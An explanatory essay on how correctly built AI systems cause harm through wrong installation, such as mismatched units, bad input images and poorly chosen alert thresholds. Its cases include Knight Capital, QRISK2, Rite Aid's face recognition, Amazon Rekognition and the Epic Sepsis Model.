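# When a correctly built AI system is installed wrongly

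## What it means for a correct AI system to be wrongly installed

Installing an AI system means connecting a model to data, choosing its settings, giving it tools and deciding who will read its output. A system can pass every test its developer set and still do harm because one of those choices does not fit the place where the system runs. Engineers knew this kind of failure in ordinary software long before machine learning. A stock-trading accident in 2012, which involved no AI, is a convenient first example.

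Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. In late July 2012 Knight began putting new code on the router's eight servers so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. A technician missed one server. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a flag that switched it on. That server kept sending orders to the market long after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million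 trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

### Who does what

Knight wrote the router, installed it and ran it. With AI, several organisations usually divide that work, so it helps to have a name for each role. The *developer* builds the model or AI system and writes its *specification*, the statement of what the system must do, given inputs and conditions of a stated kind. The *integrator* connects the system to data, tools and other software at a particular site. The *deployer* puts it to use under its own authority, and the *user* works with its output or gives it tasks. (The EU's AI Act has its own legal definitions of "provider" and "deployer", which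 do not match these roles one for one.)

One company can hold several roles at once, as Knight did when it was developer, integrator and deployer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a more typical arrangement for AI, using an invented company called RobotCorp. RobotCorp takes Google's Gemini 2.5 model, adds a set of permissions and its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its inputs and carries out its actions), and lets the resulting system write and submit changes to the company's code. Google is the developer, and RobotCorp is both integrator and deployer. In its safety argument, RobotCorp "assures the configured instance, and not the model".

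That is a sensible division of labour, but Google cannot have tested its model with RobotCorp's permissions, and RobotCorp takes the model as given. This matters because much of a language model's behaviour depends on what surrounds it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists prompts, document retrieval, tool interfaces and users' workflows among the things that shape this behaviour, and concludes that nobody can assess safety properties apart from them.

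### Assumptions, specification, requirement

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that studies what a system is for, has a compact way of describing the join. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked it out in the 1990s, and Zave describes their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" as its mature form. It fits on one line:

K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, which is what the customer wants to be true in the world. S is the specification, which covers only what happens at the machine's boundary, meaning the inputs that reach the machine and the outputs it controls. K is the set of domain assumptions, the facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. The sign ⊢ means "entail", so one can deduce R from K and S. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E instead of K and insists that the deduction must need "no further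 knowledge of the environment". If the deduction does need an extra fact, that fact is an assumption missing from K.

A wrong installation is the case where S holds, K is false and R fails.

Take an alarm for a refrigerator full of vaccines, which must stay below 8 °C.

- R: whenever the vaccines get warmer than 8 °C, a member of staff is at the refrigerator within 15 minutes.
- S: whenever the number arriving from the sensor exceeds 8, the machine sends a text message to the stored phone number within one minute.
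- K1: the sensor sits among the vaccines and reports their temperature in Celsius.
- K2: the stored number belongs to whoever is on duty.
- K3: that person comes within 14 minutes of a message.

R follows from S, K1, K2 and K3. If the vaccines pass 8 °C, the sensor's reading also passes 8 (K1). The machine then sends a message within a minute (S), the message reaches the person on duty (K2), and that person arrives within another 14 minutes (K3).

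Suppose the integrator hangs the sensor beside the cooling vent. The vaccines warm to 12 °C while the sensor reads 4, and no message goes out. The machine has still met its specification, because the reading never exceeded 8. Or suppose the integrator fits a sensor that reports in Fahrenheit. A healthy refrigerator at 5 °C then reads 41, and the machine sends one message after another, again as specified. After a few nights the staff mute the phone, and K3 becomes false as well. Jackson warned that K has to describe the surroundings as they will be once the machine is running, because machines change the habits of the people around them. The developer could feed the alarm a million readings on a test bench and find neither installation fault, since both lie outside S.

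A false assumption means the system is no longer guaranteed to work, but it doesn't mean the system will fail. A bad installation can look healthy until something relies on the false assumption. Knight's eighth server was out of step with the other seven before August 1, but the mismatch caused no harm until the first orders arrived with the flag set.

The assumptions in K also differ in who can keep them true. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, separates hypotheses about the world, such as the temperatures in which people will use a handbrake, from expectations of people, such as a driver pressing the accelerator to start. No machine can enforce an expectation, so somebody has to write a procedure for it and see that people follow it. In the refrigerator example, K1 depends on a competent fitter doing a single afternoon's work, while K3 depends on an organisation continuing to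 answer its phone.

AI makes both halves of the formula less definite. The specification of a learned system is usually statistical, such as the percentage of cases the system finds on a certain kind of data. Van Lamsweerde notes that requirements of the form "in at least X% of the cases" make such arguments much more complicated, and that there is little support for handling them. K must also include the claim that the data at the site resemble the data used to measure that percentage, which is much harder to check than the position of a sensor.

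### Parts built for a setting nobody has seen yet

The same machine can satisfy R at one site and fail to satisfy it at another. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a door lock with a password. The lock works in an office, where people remember their passwords and keep them private. In a care home, residents forget their passwords and share them, so the lock no longer keeps anyone out. A developer who sells to many sites therefore needs a way to hand over the assumptions about the site along with the product.

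ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, recognises a "safety element out of context", which is a part that a supplier develops before there is a particular vehicle to put it in. Safety work normally starts from the vehicle and its hazards, so the supplier has to assume a vehicle. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that the supplier writes down the safety requirements and surrounding design it expects, then develops the part as though they were real. Whoever later builds the part into a vehicle must establish that the assumptions are valid there. If any of them is not, either the vehicle or the part has to change.

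*Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), by the certification company Intertek, lists *assumptions of use* among the documents supplied with such a part. These are conditions that the supplier expects the final system to meet, such as timing limits or safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle. The term applies directly to AI, where an assumption of use is a condition about the system's surroundings that must hold for the specification to yield a safe result. A *misconfiguration* is an installation choice that makes one of these assumptions false. The supplier also provides a safety manual, which the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, defines as a description of the constraints and required activities for integrating the part.

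Šljivo and colleagues write each assumption as half of a contract, in which the component guarantees G if its surroundings satisfy A. Strong contracts hold in every system for which the supplier intends the component, while weak contracts hold only in some, for instance where an algorithm's accuracy depends on the physical properties of the machine around it. Most accuracy figures for AI models are weak contracts, even when the sales material presents them as strong ones.

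The car industry's standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), asks for assumptions but, according to Šljivo and colleagues, doesn't explain how to capture and validate them systematically. Its clause on out-of-context elements is in a part that is only "informative". *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) identifies a separate difficulty, the division of safety work among chip makers, their customers and the carmaker. But AI is further behind. A review of audits of AI systems, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), found that model providers and integrators rarely worked together to trace the whole supply chain. Compatibility, an obvious thing to audit when two parties combine their products, appeared in less than 10% of the works reviewed.

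Checking each part separately would not be enough. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that accidents can arise from the interaction of components that each meet their own requirements. Šljivo and colleagues likewise write that "safety is a system property". Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a handbrake controller that releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning starts, the engine speeds up to power it, and the brake releases even though nobody meant to drive. The air conditioning, the engine and the brake controller have all met their specifications, but the correct behaviour of one component has made an assumption of another false.

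Similar faults occur in software built around language models. *LIDL* (2026) presents a tool for locating them. It draws on 146 defects in such software and reports that they often come from the interaction between the code and the model rather than from errors in the code alone. In one case, the fault was in a configuration file. In another, when users asked an assistant "what can you do?", the application sent a research agent to search the web.

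### Neighbouring failures

The formula also helps distinguish a wrong installation from similar problems. In a *model defect*, K is true but S fails. For example, the sensor is in the right place and the number passes 8, but no message goes out. In an *attack*, somebody tries to make K or S fail, for example by warming the vaccines while holding ice against the sensor. *Deliberate misuse* can happen even when the system works and is installed correctly, because a person uses it for a harmful purpose.

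Some false assumptions do not come from an installer. One explanation for a serious Airbus A320 accident on a wet runway in Warsaw was that the braking logic relied on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving along the runway. Van Lamsweerde presents this only as a possible cause, and points out that the assumption is false when a plane aquaplanes. If this explanation is right, rain made K false, without any choice by the airline or the airport.

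Attacks are the hardest failures to separate from wrong installation. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorts failures of deployed AI by the layer in which they begin, and puts prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads) under integration, alongside out-of-date document indexes. This is defensible because an integrator often decides what untrusted text the model will see. But attacks differ from faults such as a misplaced sensor, because an attacker looks for a gap and adapts when somebody closes it. Van Lamsweerde accordingly treats security as an extension of the problem, in which the engineer must also describe the malicious parties in the world. He asks how far this should go, for example whether the designer of a handbrake should worry about car thieves.

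From the outside these failures can look identical. Bajaj notes that "the model returned wrong output" may describe a stale index, a silent update by the model's provider or a missing check on the answer, and that each needs a different repair. The obvious test is to run the same system where its assumptions hold and see whether the failure goes away. Some evidence suggests that failures of AI agents, which are systems that act through tools, often would go away or at least change. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collects failures in which the configuration (how much the agent did between check-ins with a person, and whether anyone could undo the result) shaped what went wrong more often than the model's competence did. However, the collection concerns failures between people and agents, which made this result likely.

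### When "correctly built" is itself in dispute

All of this gives a clean verdict only if somebody settled K before the integrator arrived. Often nobody did.

Suppose the alarm's manual gives no instructions for placing the sensor. The integrator made K1 false, but the developer never stated K1. There was therefore never a complete argument from S to R, and it is odd to call such a product correct. Jackson would side with the integrator. When software satisfies its specification and the results are disastrous, he attributes the failure to errors in the requirements, including faulty reasoning about the environment. Applied without qualification, his view implies that most wrong installations are developers' mistakes discovered late.

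That seems too strong for a product sold to a thousand sites. Jackson was writing about projects in which the people who specify the machine can study the place where it will be installed, and a developer of general-purpose models cannot do that. Jackson also concedes that any general statement about the environment may have unlimited exceptions, in which case no list of assumptions can be complete. It is still fair to ask developers to write down the assumptions they knowingly rely on. One reason Easterbrook gives for doing so is that designers sometimes simplify by assuming things they know people may violate, and the record shows where the system should not be installed. Even this is difficult with learned systems, because nobody ever consciously formulated much of K. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) describes the assumptions as encoded in the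 datasets, which the integrator may never see.

The other dispute concerns assumptions that the system could have checked for itself. An alarm that receives the number 41 from a working refrigerator could require someone to confirm the unit before it starts. The developer would in effect be moving a condition from K to S. The control-theory paper proposes something similar for AI. The system would compare the data it receives in operation with its training and test data, so that it can warn the surrounding software when its output should not be trusted.

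The formula shows that a machine can check only what crosses its boundary. Jackson's example is a lift that should cancel a passenger's request if the passenger gets out early. No program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because the equipment doesn't detect who got out. The alarm can flag a reading of 41 as suspect, but it cannot detect that the stored phone number belongs to someone who left in March. So an integrator has a much stronger complaint about the Fahrenheit sensor than about the phone number. People argue over the many AI cases in between, where a check was possible but would have been unreliable or expensive.

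Knight Capital is also a disputed case, because its failure can be blamed on either the installation or the software. A technician missed a server, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. But its developers had also left a dead function, Power Peg, where live orders could still call it, and reused its old flag for something new. In 2005 they had moved the counter that was meant to stop Power Peg, and they never retested the function. The router also lacked an adequate control comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. The SEC faulted Knight both for lacking controls over the deployment of new code and for failing to prevent the activation of old code, and Knight paid $12 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings. Because Knight had written, installed and operated the router itself, the SEC never had to decide how much of the loss belonged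 to each role.

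## Wrong inputs: images, sensors and data feeds

The vaccine alarm's sensor was beside the cooling vent, so it correctly measured the temperature there instead of the temperature of the vaccines. Data for an AI system usually go through more steps. They may pass through a measuring device, a file, a database and another company's software before they reach the model, and somebody has to configure each step. A mistake at any step can give the model a value that looks normal but is false.

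### The journey of one blood test

Suppose a hospital buys a model that estimates a patient's risk of some complication from blood glucose alone. The developer fitted it to readings in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the usual unit in the United States:

logit = −6 + 0.03 × glucose

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

The logit is a score that can take any value, and the second line converts it into a probability. At 200 mg/dL the logit is −6 + 6 = 0, so the risk is 50%. British laboratories report glucose in millimoles per litre (mmol/L), so they would report the same concentration as 11.1. If the integrator passes 11.1 to the model without converting it, the logit is −6 + 0.333 = −5.667 and the risk is about 0.3%. The formula accepts any number, so no error message appears.

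The reading could also have gone wrong earlier. A nurse may draw the blood just after a meal, although the developer's data came from fasting patients. The measuring device may be at fault. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a man whose glucose meter gave a false result after he used an expired cartridge of test strips. When one program writes the reading to a file and another reads it, the decimal comma can be lost, turning 11,1 into 111. The integrator may connect the model to the wrong database field, such as glucose in urine. And if the right field is empty, some programs substitute zero, which here gives an untested patient a risk of 0.25%, apparently the lowest on the ward.

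The units error would be hard to spot from the results. Readings between 4 and 30 mmol/L would all produce risks between 0.3% and 0.6%, when the correct risks range from 2% to almost 100%. No alerts would go off, and staff might conclude that their patients were doing well. The formula would still rank patients correctly, so a site that checked only whether sicker patients score higher would find nothing wrong. The opposite mistake would be much easier to notice. If the model expected mmol/L and received mg/dL, it would give nearly everyone a risk close to 100%, and staff would complain within the hour.

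A range check catches some unit errors but not all. Software that rejects any glucose value below 20 mg/dL will stop a reading of 11.1 mmol/L that is misread as 11.1 mg/dL. It will accept a reading of 25 mmol/L misread the same way, because 25 is above the limit, even though the true value is a dangerously high 450 mg/dL. The check therefore catches most misread values but misses those of some of the sickest patients. For some other quantities, such as weight, no range works, because 150 is a believable adult weight in both pounds and kilograms.

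A mapping fault may have gone unnoticed in British general practice for about seven years. The QRISK2 algorithm estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and the software company TPP had built it into SystmOne, its record system for family doctors. In April 2016 TPP found errors in the code mapping, the rules that match coded entries in a patient's record to the calculator's inputs. An NHS letter carried by Pulse, a magazine for doctors, warned that scores going back to 2009 might be inaccurate. The errors arose when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the record. Scores were unaffected if doctors cleared the form and typed in the details themselves, or if they used QRISK2 online.

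That comparison makes this an unusually clear case, because the same algorithm worked wherever the mapping was not involved. The error affected up to 270,000 patients (Digital Health, *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected*, 2016). The MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, said that the scores could be too high or too low but that the overall risk to the affected patients was low. NHS England (2017) later set out a payment to practices of £6.50 per affected patient towards reassessing them. Errors in both directions may help explain why nobody noticed sooner, since the average across a practice may have looked ordinary. A doctor also cannot tell by looking at a patient that a ten-year risk of 12% should have been 17%.

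### Pictures that change on the way

Images depend on dozens of settings, many of which no one thinks of as inputs to a model. Breast-screening machines, for example, process their X-ray pictures to suit the human eye, by reducing noise, sharpening edges and adjusting contrast. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies design their products around these processed pictures, largely because clinics rarely keep the raw data for long. It cites a study in which an upgrade to the processing software changed the sharpness of the pictures so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, but the AI began to recall about four times as many cases for further tests, until somebody adjusted its threshold.

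To find out how much these settings vary in practice, Mackenzie and colleagues collected the information stored with test images from 498 machines across the UK. They found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its control software. The five screening units with Fujifilm machines all had different processing settings. One unit with a Siemens machine had a setting named after the unit and found nowhere else in the survey. The manufacturers also store the processing details in different places in the file, so even an automatic check is awkward to write.

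The audit did not run any AI on these machines, so it measures the variety of inputs but does not directly measure errors. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They tested Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 women. It behaved much the same across the three manufacturers, but among Hologic machines it recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. These were different women, so the machine may not explain the whole gap, though Kelly and colleagues treat it as a shift in the data.

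It is hard to call anyone here careless. A service engineer updates an X-ray machine, perhaps without knowing that an AI reads its images, and the radiologists see no difference. But the update has made an assumption of use false. Mackenzie and colleagues divide the job of preventing this among AI suppliers, equipment manufacturers, screening units and medical physics services. That division is fair, but each party can assume that another is checking.

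### What the incident reports count

In 2023 a team at Macquarie University in Australia published a detailed study of where medical AI goes wrong. They searched MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of reports on deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. They looked for reports from January 2015 to October 2021 on 508 devices that other researchers had described as using machine learning, then confirmed which devices did use it. This left 266 events involving 25 devices. Two researchers classified every event independently, then resolved their disagreements.

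They attributed 218 events (82%) to problems with the data going into the device and 28 (11%) to problems inside it, mostly wrong results from the algorithm. Problems with how people used the devices accounted for only 18 events (7%), but ten of those harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems. Use problems were therefore 4.2 times as likely to do harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

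Some of the individual cases closely resemble the refrigerator alarm. In one, a user of a diagnostic ultrasound machine had made their own imaging presets instead of using the manufacturer's. The scan failed to show that a valve in the patient's heart was leaking badly, treatment came late, and the patient died, although nobody knows how much difference the delay made. In another case, seven patients received more radiation than their doctors intended. Radiotherapy planning software needs a calibration curve to convert the brightness of a CT scan into tissue density, and somebody had wrongly defined the curve as absolute density. Like the glucose model, the software then used the wrong quantity in its calculations. In a third case, nobody had validated a treatment couch for use with the planning software. The couch's density differed from the one in the software's model, so the calculated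 dose was wrong.

But the 82% doesn't measure installers' mistakes. In 203 of the 218 input events the device captured no data, usually because of a mechanical failure such as a scanner arm that moved by itself or a part that overheated, and the team classed these as device problems. A single mammography device supplied 184 of the 266 events, or 69%. Without it, by the team's counts, input problems would make up about 34 of the remaining 82 events, roughly 40%. The events that most resemble wrong installation are the 15 in which a device captured faulty data and the 11 in which a user chose wrong settings, positioned something badly or made a similar mistake. Together they are about a tenth of the total, and worn parts explain some of the 15.

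The 4.2 ratio also needs careful interpretation. Five of the 18 use problems were cases in which a home heart monitor reported a normal rhythm while the user was having a heart attack, which the monitor could not detect and was not sold to detect. These users misunderstood the product's purpose, and no setting was wrong. People also probably report a mistaken setting mainly when somebody gets hurt, which would raise the ratio. Manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports, and several of them blamed the user. One said that "the system and software functioned as designed". A maker of radiotherapy software also said its device had worked as designed, but added that it would consider changes to prevent similar errors.

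Later studies cover more devices but don't settle the matter. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports on FDA-cleared AI devices, and fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. They also found that mistakes by users and analysts had been filed under the wrong headings. In one case, an analyst's error produced a false negative on a heart scan, but the report was filed as an injury from the device.

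Two studies of recalls seem to contradict each other about usage problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Usage problems were the most common kind among the recalled devices, appearing in 12 of them, and were associated with about 3.3 times the hazard of recall, though the 95% credible interval is very wide (0.97 to 10.71). *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues), published a year earlier, examined 162 recalls and attributed 42% to software design and only two, about 1%, to use error.

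The two studies count different things. Chen and colleagues used the root cause recorded for each recall, which comes mainly from the manufacturer's investigation. Ren and colleagues noted whether anyone had ever reported a usage problem with the device, whatever the reason for the recall. If a company recalled a scanner over a software bug and users had also reported usage problems with it, the two studies could classify the recall differently and both be right. Ren and colleagues also write that usage problems most often "triggered" recalls, which their method can't show. The 2026 review *From model failure to system harm* points out that none of this gives a rate of harm.

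### A system that refuses poor photographs

A developer who expects bad inputs can make the system reject them. Google did this with its system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. The system's results in Thailand became a standard example of how a good model performs in a real clinic. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes, emailed the pictures to a specialist and usually waited one to two weeks for an answer, which the AI could give immediately.

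The system was trained on high-quality scans and rejected any picture below a set standard. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff had to tell those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't leave work. Nurses found this especially frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected picture, and some lost time retaking or editing photographs. The system also had to upload every image over the internet. One nurse told Beede and colleagues about patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m.: "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients."

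None of this means the model read eyes badly. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a trial in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020, with 7,651 patients in the analysis. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. Staff referred 31.5% of the patients for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Google later used the system in other countries, and its *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* says more than 200,000 people have been screened. One lesson it lists is that training data should reflect the quality of real-world data.

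Rejecting poor photographs, as the system in the Thai clinics did, finds more disease than scoring them if the share of patients who don't make the trip to another clinic is smaller than the share of disease the model would miss in those photographs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 patients have poor photographs and 20 of them have the disease. If the system rejects all 200, it sends 180 healthy people to another clinic unnecessarily. If a quarter of patients never make the trip, five of the 20 sick patients go undiagnosed, assuming the specialist catches the rest. If the system instead scores the photographs and misses 40% of the disease, eight sick patients go undiagnosed and are wrongly told they don't have it. The developer can measure the model's miss rate in a laboratory, but the share of patients who don't make the trip depends on buses, wages and distances around a particular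 clinic, so the developer can't set the standard for rejection well without asking the site.

It also matters where a rejected case goes. The Thai clinics had no second reader on site, but in British breast screening two people already read each mammogram. If Google's mammography system rejects a case there, it can stay with the human readers, and the woman does not need to be told. The system rejects images smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, sets with missing or extra views, and cases where the woman has breast implants. Kelly and colleagues calculated that using the AI as the second reader would cut human readings before arbitration by 46.4%, even with the rejected cases included.

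A more basic limit of rejection is that it only catches inputs that look bad. A quality filter would reject a blurred retinal image but pass a sharp one filed under the wrong patient's name, and it would not have caught the QRISK2 error.

### A system that scores them anyway

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops. According to the FTC, Rite Aid kept a watchlist of people it suspected of shoplifting and other offences. Cameras photographed everyone who came in, software from outside vendors compared each face with the watchlist, and staff received an alert on their phones when the match score passed a threshold. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

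The first vendor had warned Rite Aid that "without good quality photos, an enrollment is not useful". Rite Aid then wrote a policy that each watchlist photograph should show an evenly lit face with both ears visible, no glasses and a neutral expression. According to the FTC, staff regularly ignored the policy and used stills from security cameras, phone snapshots and even photographs of video monitors. One employee told a vendor that most of the images from the face-recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because the cameras did not adjust to changing daylight and many incidents happened at night.

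The software still scored these pictures. A bad picture of a shopper affects only the comparisons from one visit, but a bad watchlist picture does far more damage because the software compares it with every customer in every shop that uses the system until somebody deletes it. The FTC describes one watchlist entry that set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. Staff in the Bronx added another in May 2020, and by July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of all those in the system. More than 99% of that entry's alerts came from in or near Los Angeles.

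Rite Aid could have found the problem by checking the accuracy of its facial recognition software. The FTC says that the company did not test the software's accuracy before using it, asked neither vendor for test results, and did not measure false matches during its pilot. Later it had a tool for recording whether each alert was right, but between December 2019 and July 2020 staff left about two-thirds of alerts without any record. Even so, they logged thousands of false matches in those months. One false match led employees to stop and search an 11-year-old girl. In another case, they called the police on a Black woman after an alert matched her to a picture that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

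In Thailand, refusing bad pictures caused problems for nurses and patients, who complained straight away. Rite Aid accepted bad pictures, and the resulting harm fell on shoppers, whom the company had not told about the system. A false match therefore had very little effect on the people running the system, while each rejected photograph would have meant one fewer suspect on the list. Rite Aid had trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

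ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* reported that Rite Aid settled and accepted a ban on using face recognition in its shops, but "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about the technology. Nobody can say how many of the false matches came from the photographs and how many from the software. The FTC notes that many face-recognition products make more false matches for Black and Asian people and have higher error rates for women, and better lighting might not fix this. The first vendor knew that poor photographs were useless but still supplied a system that let staff enrol them, and its contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification.

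## Wrong thresholds and alert settings

At Rite Aid, staff received an alert whenever a match score passed a threshold. Many AI systems work this way. The model produces a score, the threshold turns it into an alert or a declared match, and a person or another program acts on the result. Someone also has to decide who receives the alert, how often the system recalculates the score, and how long it waits before sending another alert.

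Developers often leave thresholds and alert settings to the deployer, because the right threshold depends on what happens after an alert. A false alarm that makes a nurse look at a chart does much less harm than one that brings the police to a shopper. The deployer knows what an alert will lead to and how many people are free to respond, but it often has no measurements of how a given threshold will perform at its site.

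### One model at two sites

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that set off an alert. *Specificity* is the share of everyone else for whom the system stays silent. *Prevalence* is the share of real cases among all the people the system checks. *Positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of alerts that are correct, and it follows from the other three:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

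If a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 1,000 patients at a hospital where 10% have the condition, it catches 80 of the 100 sick patients and raises false alarms for 90 of the other 900. Of its 170 alerts, 80 are right, or 47%. If it checks 1,000 patients at a hospital where 1% have the condition, it catches 8 of the 10 sick patients and raises false alarms for 99 of the other 990, so only 8 of its 107 alerts are right, or 7.5%.

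Both hospitals use the same model and threshold. To get back to a PPV of 47%, the second hospital would need a false alarm rate of about 0.9% among its healthy patients, instead of 10%. A PPV in a developer's brochure therefore applies only to places with a similar prevalence.

### Amazon's default of 80%

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service. The ACLU compared photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs, using Rekognition's default settings, which reported any match scoring at least 80%. The software wrongly matched 28 members, according to the ACLU's *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots*. Connecticut Public (2018) reported that people of colour accounted for 39% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress.

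Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. A spokesperson said that 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" and that Amazon advised police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, then recommended 99%. Amazon reran the test at 99% with 850,000 faces and reported no misidentifications, according to the CCTV User Group.

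At a given threshold, searching a larger database tends to produce more false matches. The ACLU's test compared about 13.4 million pairs of faces and produced 28 false matches, or roughly two per million comparisons. At that rate, the same test against a database of 850,000 faces would produce about 950. A threshold that works for a small watchlist may be far too low for a national one. Amazon's rerun showed that a higher threshold can prevent false matches even in a large database. But a high threshold can also reject true matches, and measuring how often this happens requires a test with people who are in the database.

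The ACLU used the default threshold of 80%, and a police force could easily have done the same. The ACLU pointed out that Amazon's website showed 80% for "Face-Based User Verification", and called the product "dangerous out of the box". *About-Face*, by the US government watchdog group POGO, describes a system that Amazon helped the police in Washington County, Oregon, to develop. The system had no threshold and returned a ranked list of the most likely faces, however low their scores were. Amazon would not tell Gizmodo whether it tracked its customers' thresholds. It also said that police who didn't use the recommended 99% threshold were not using the product irresponsibly, which made the recommendation easy to ignore.

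An installer can reasonably take a default threshold as the developer's advice. If Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for police work, as Wood said, the default conflicted with that recommendation, and anyone who read only the settings wouldn't have known. A developer who can't know how the system will be used could leave the field blank or choose a default that makes mistakes easy to notice. With a default of 99%, someone sorting family photographs would soon see that pictures were missing and lower the threshold. But police who use a threshold that is too low get a plausible suspect and may never learn that the match was false.

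The ACLU tested software from 2018, so its result doesn't give an error rate for today's. In June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of Rekognition's face matching, which it later extended indefinitely. AWS's general guidance, *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, still recommends a 99% threshold where accuracy is important and says that 80% may be acceptable for a personal photo collection, but it leaves the choice to the customer.

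### The Epic Sepsis Model

Both sides agreed that Rekognition's 80% threshold was wrong for police work, but with the Epic Sepsis Model, people disputed both the threshold and the model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose medical record software is used by more than half of US hospitals, released the model's first version in 2018. It is a logistic regression, like the glucose formula but with many more inputs, and it regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Epic suggested setting the alert threshold between 5 and 8. A committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

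In 2021 a team at that university published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The score had reached 6 before the sepsis began in only 33% of the sepsis cases. The model still flagged 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reported that if staff re-examined patients at every alert, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would need to assess 109 patients to find one case.

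The team also measured discrimination, which is how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. The Michigan team found an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

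Epic objected that the researchers had "picked a low threshold value", which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said, in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that each health system has to set thresholds for each type of user.

A higher threshold would indeed have reduced the false alarms. But 6 was within Epic's suggested range, and Michigan's hospital used it. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more cases, and it was already missing two-thirds of them. In 2023 Epic responded to a different study by telling Becker's that a threshold above the one most customers used would delay alerts. Both replies are correct, but neither explains the low AUROC. AUROC is calculated across all possible thresholds, so changing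 the threshold could not have raised it from 0.63 to 0.76.

Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a member of the Michigan team, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh thought this definition was of little use to a hospital, though he did not think Epic had done its analysis wrongly.

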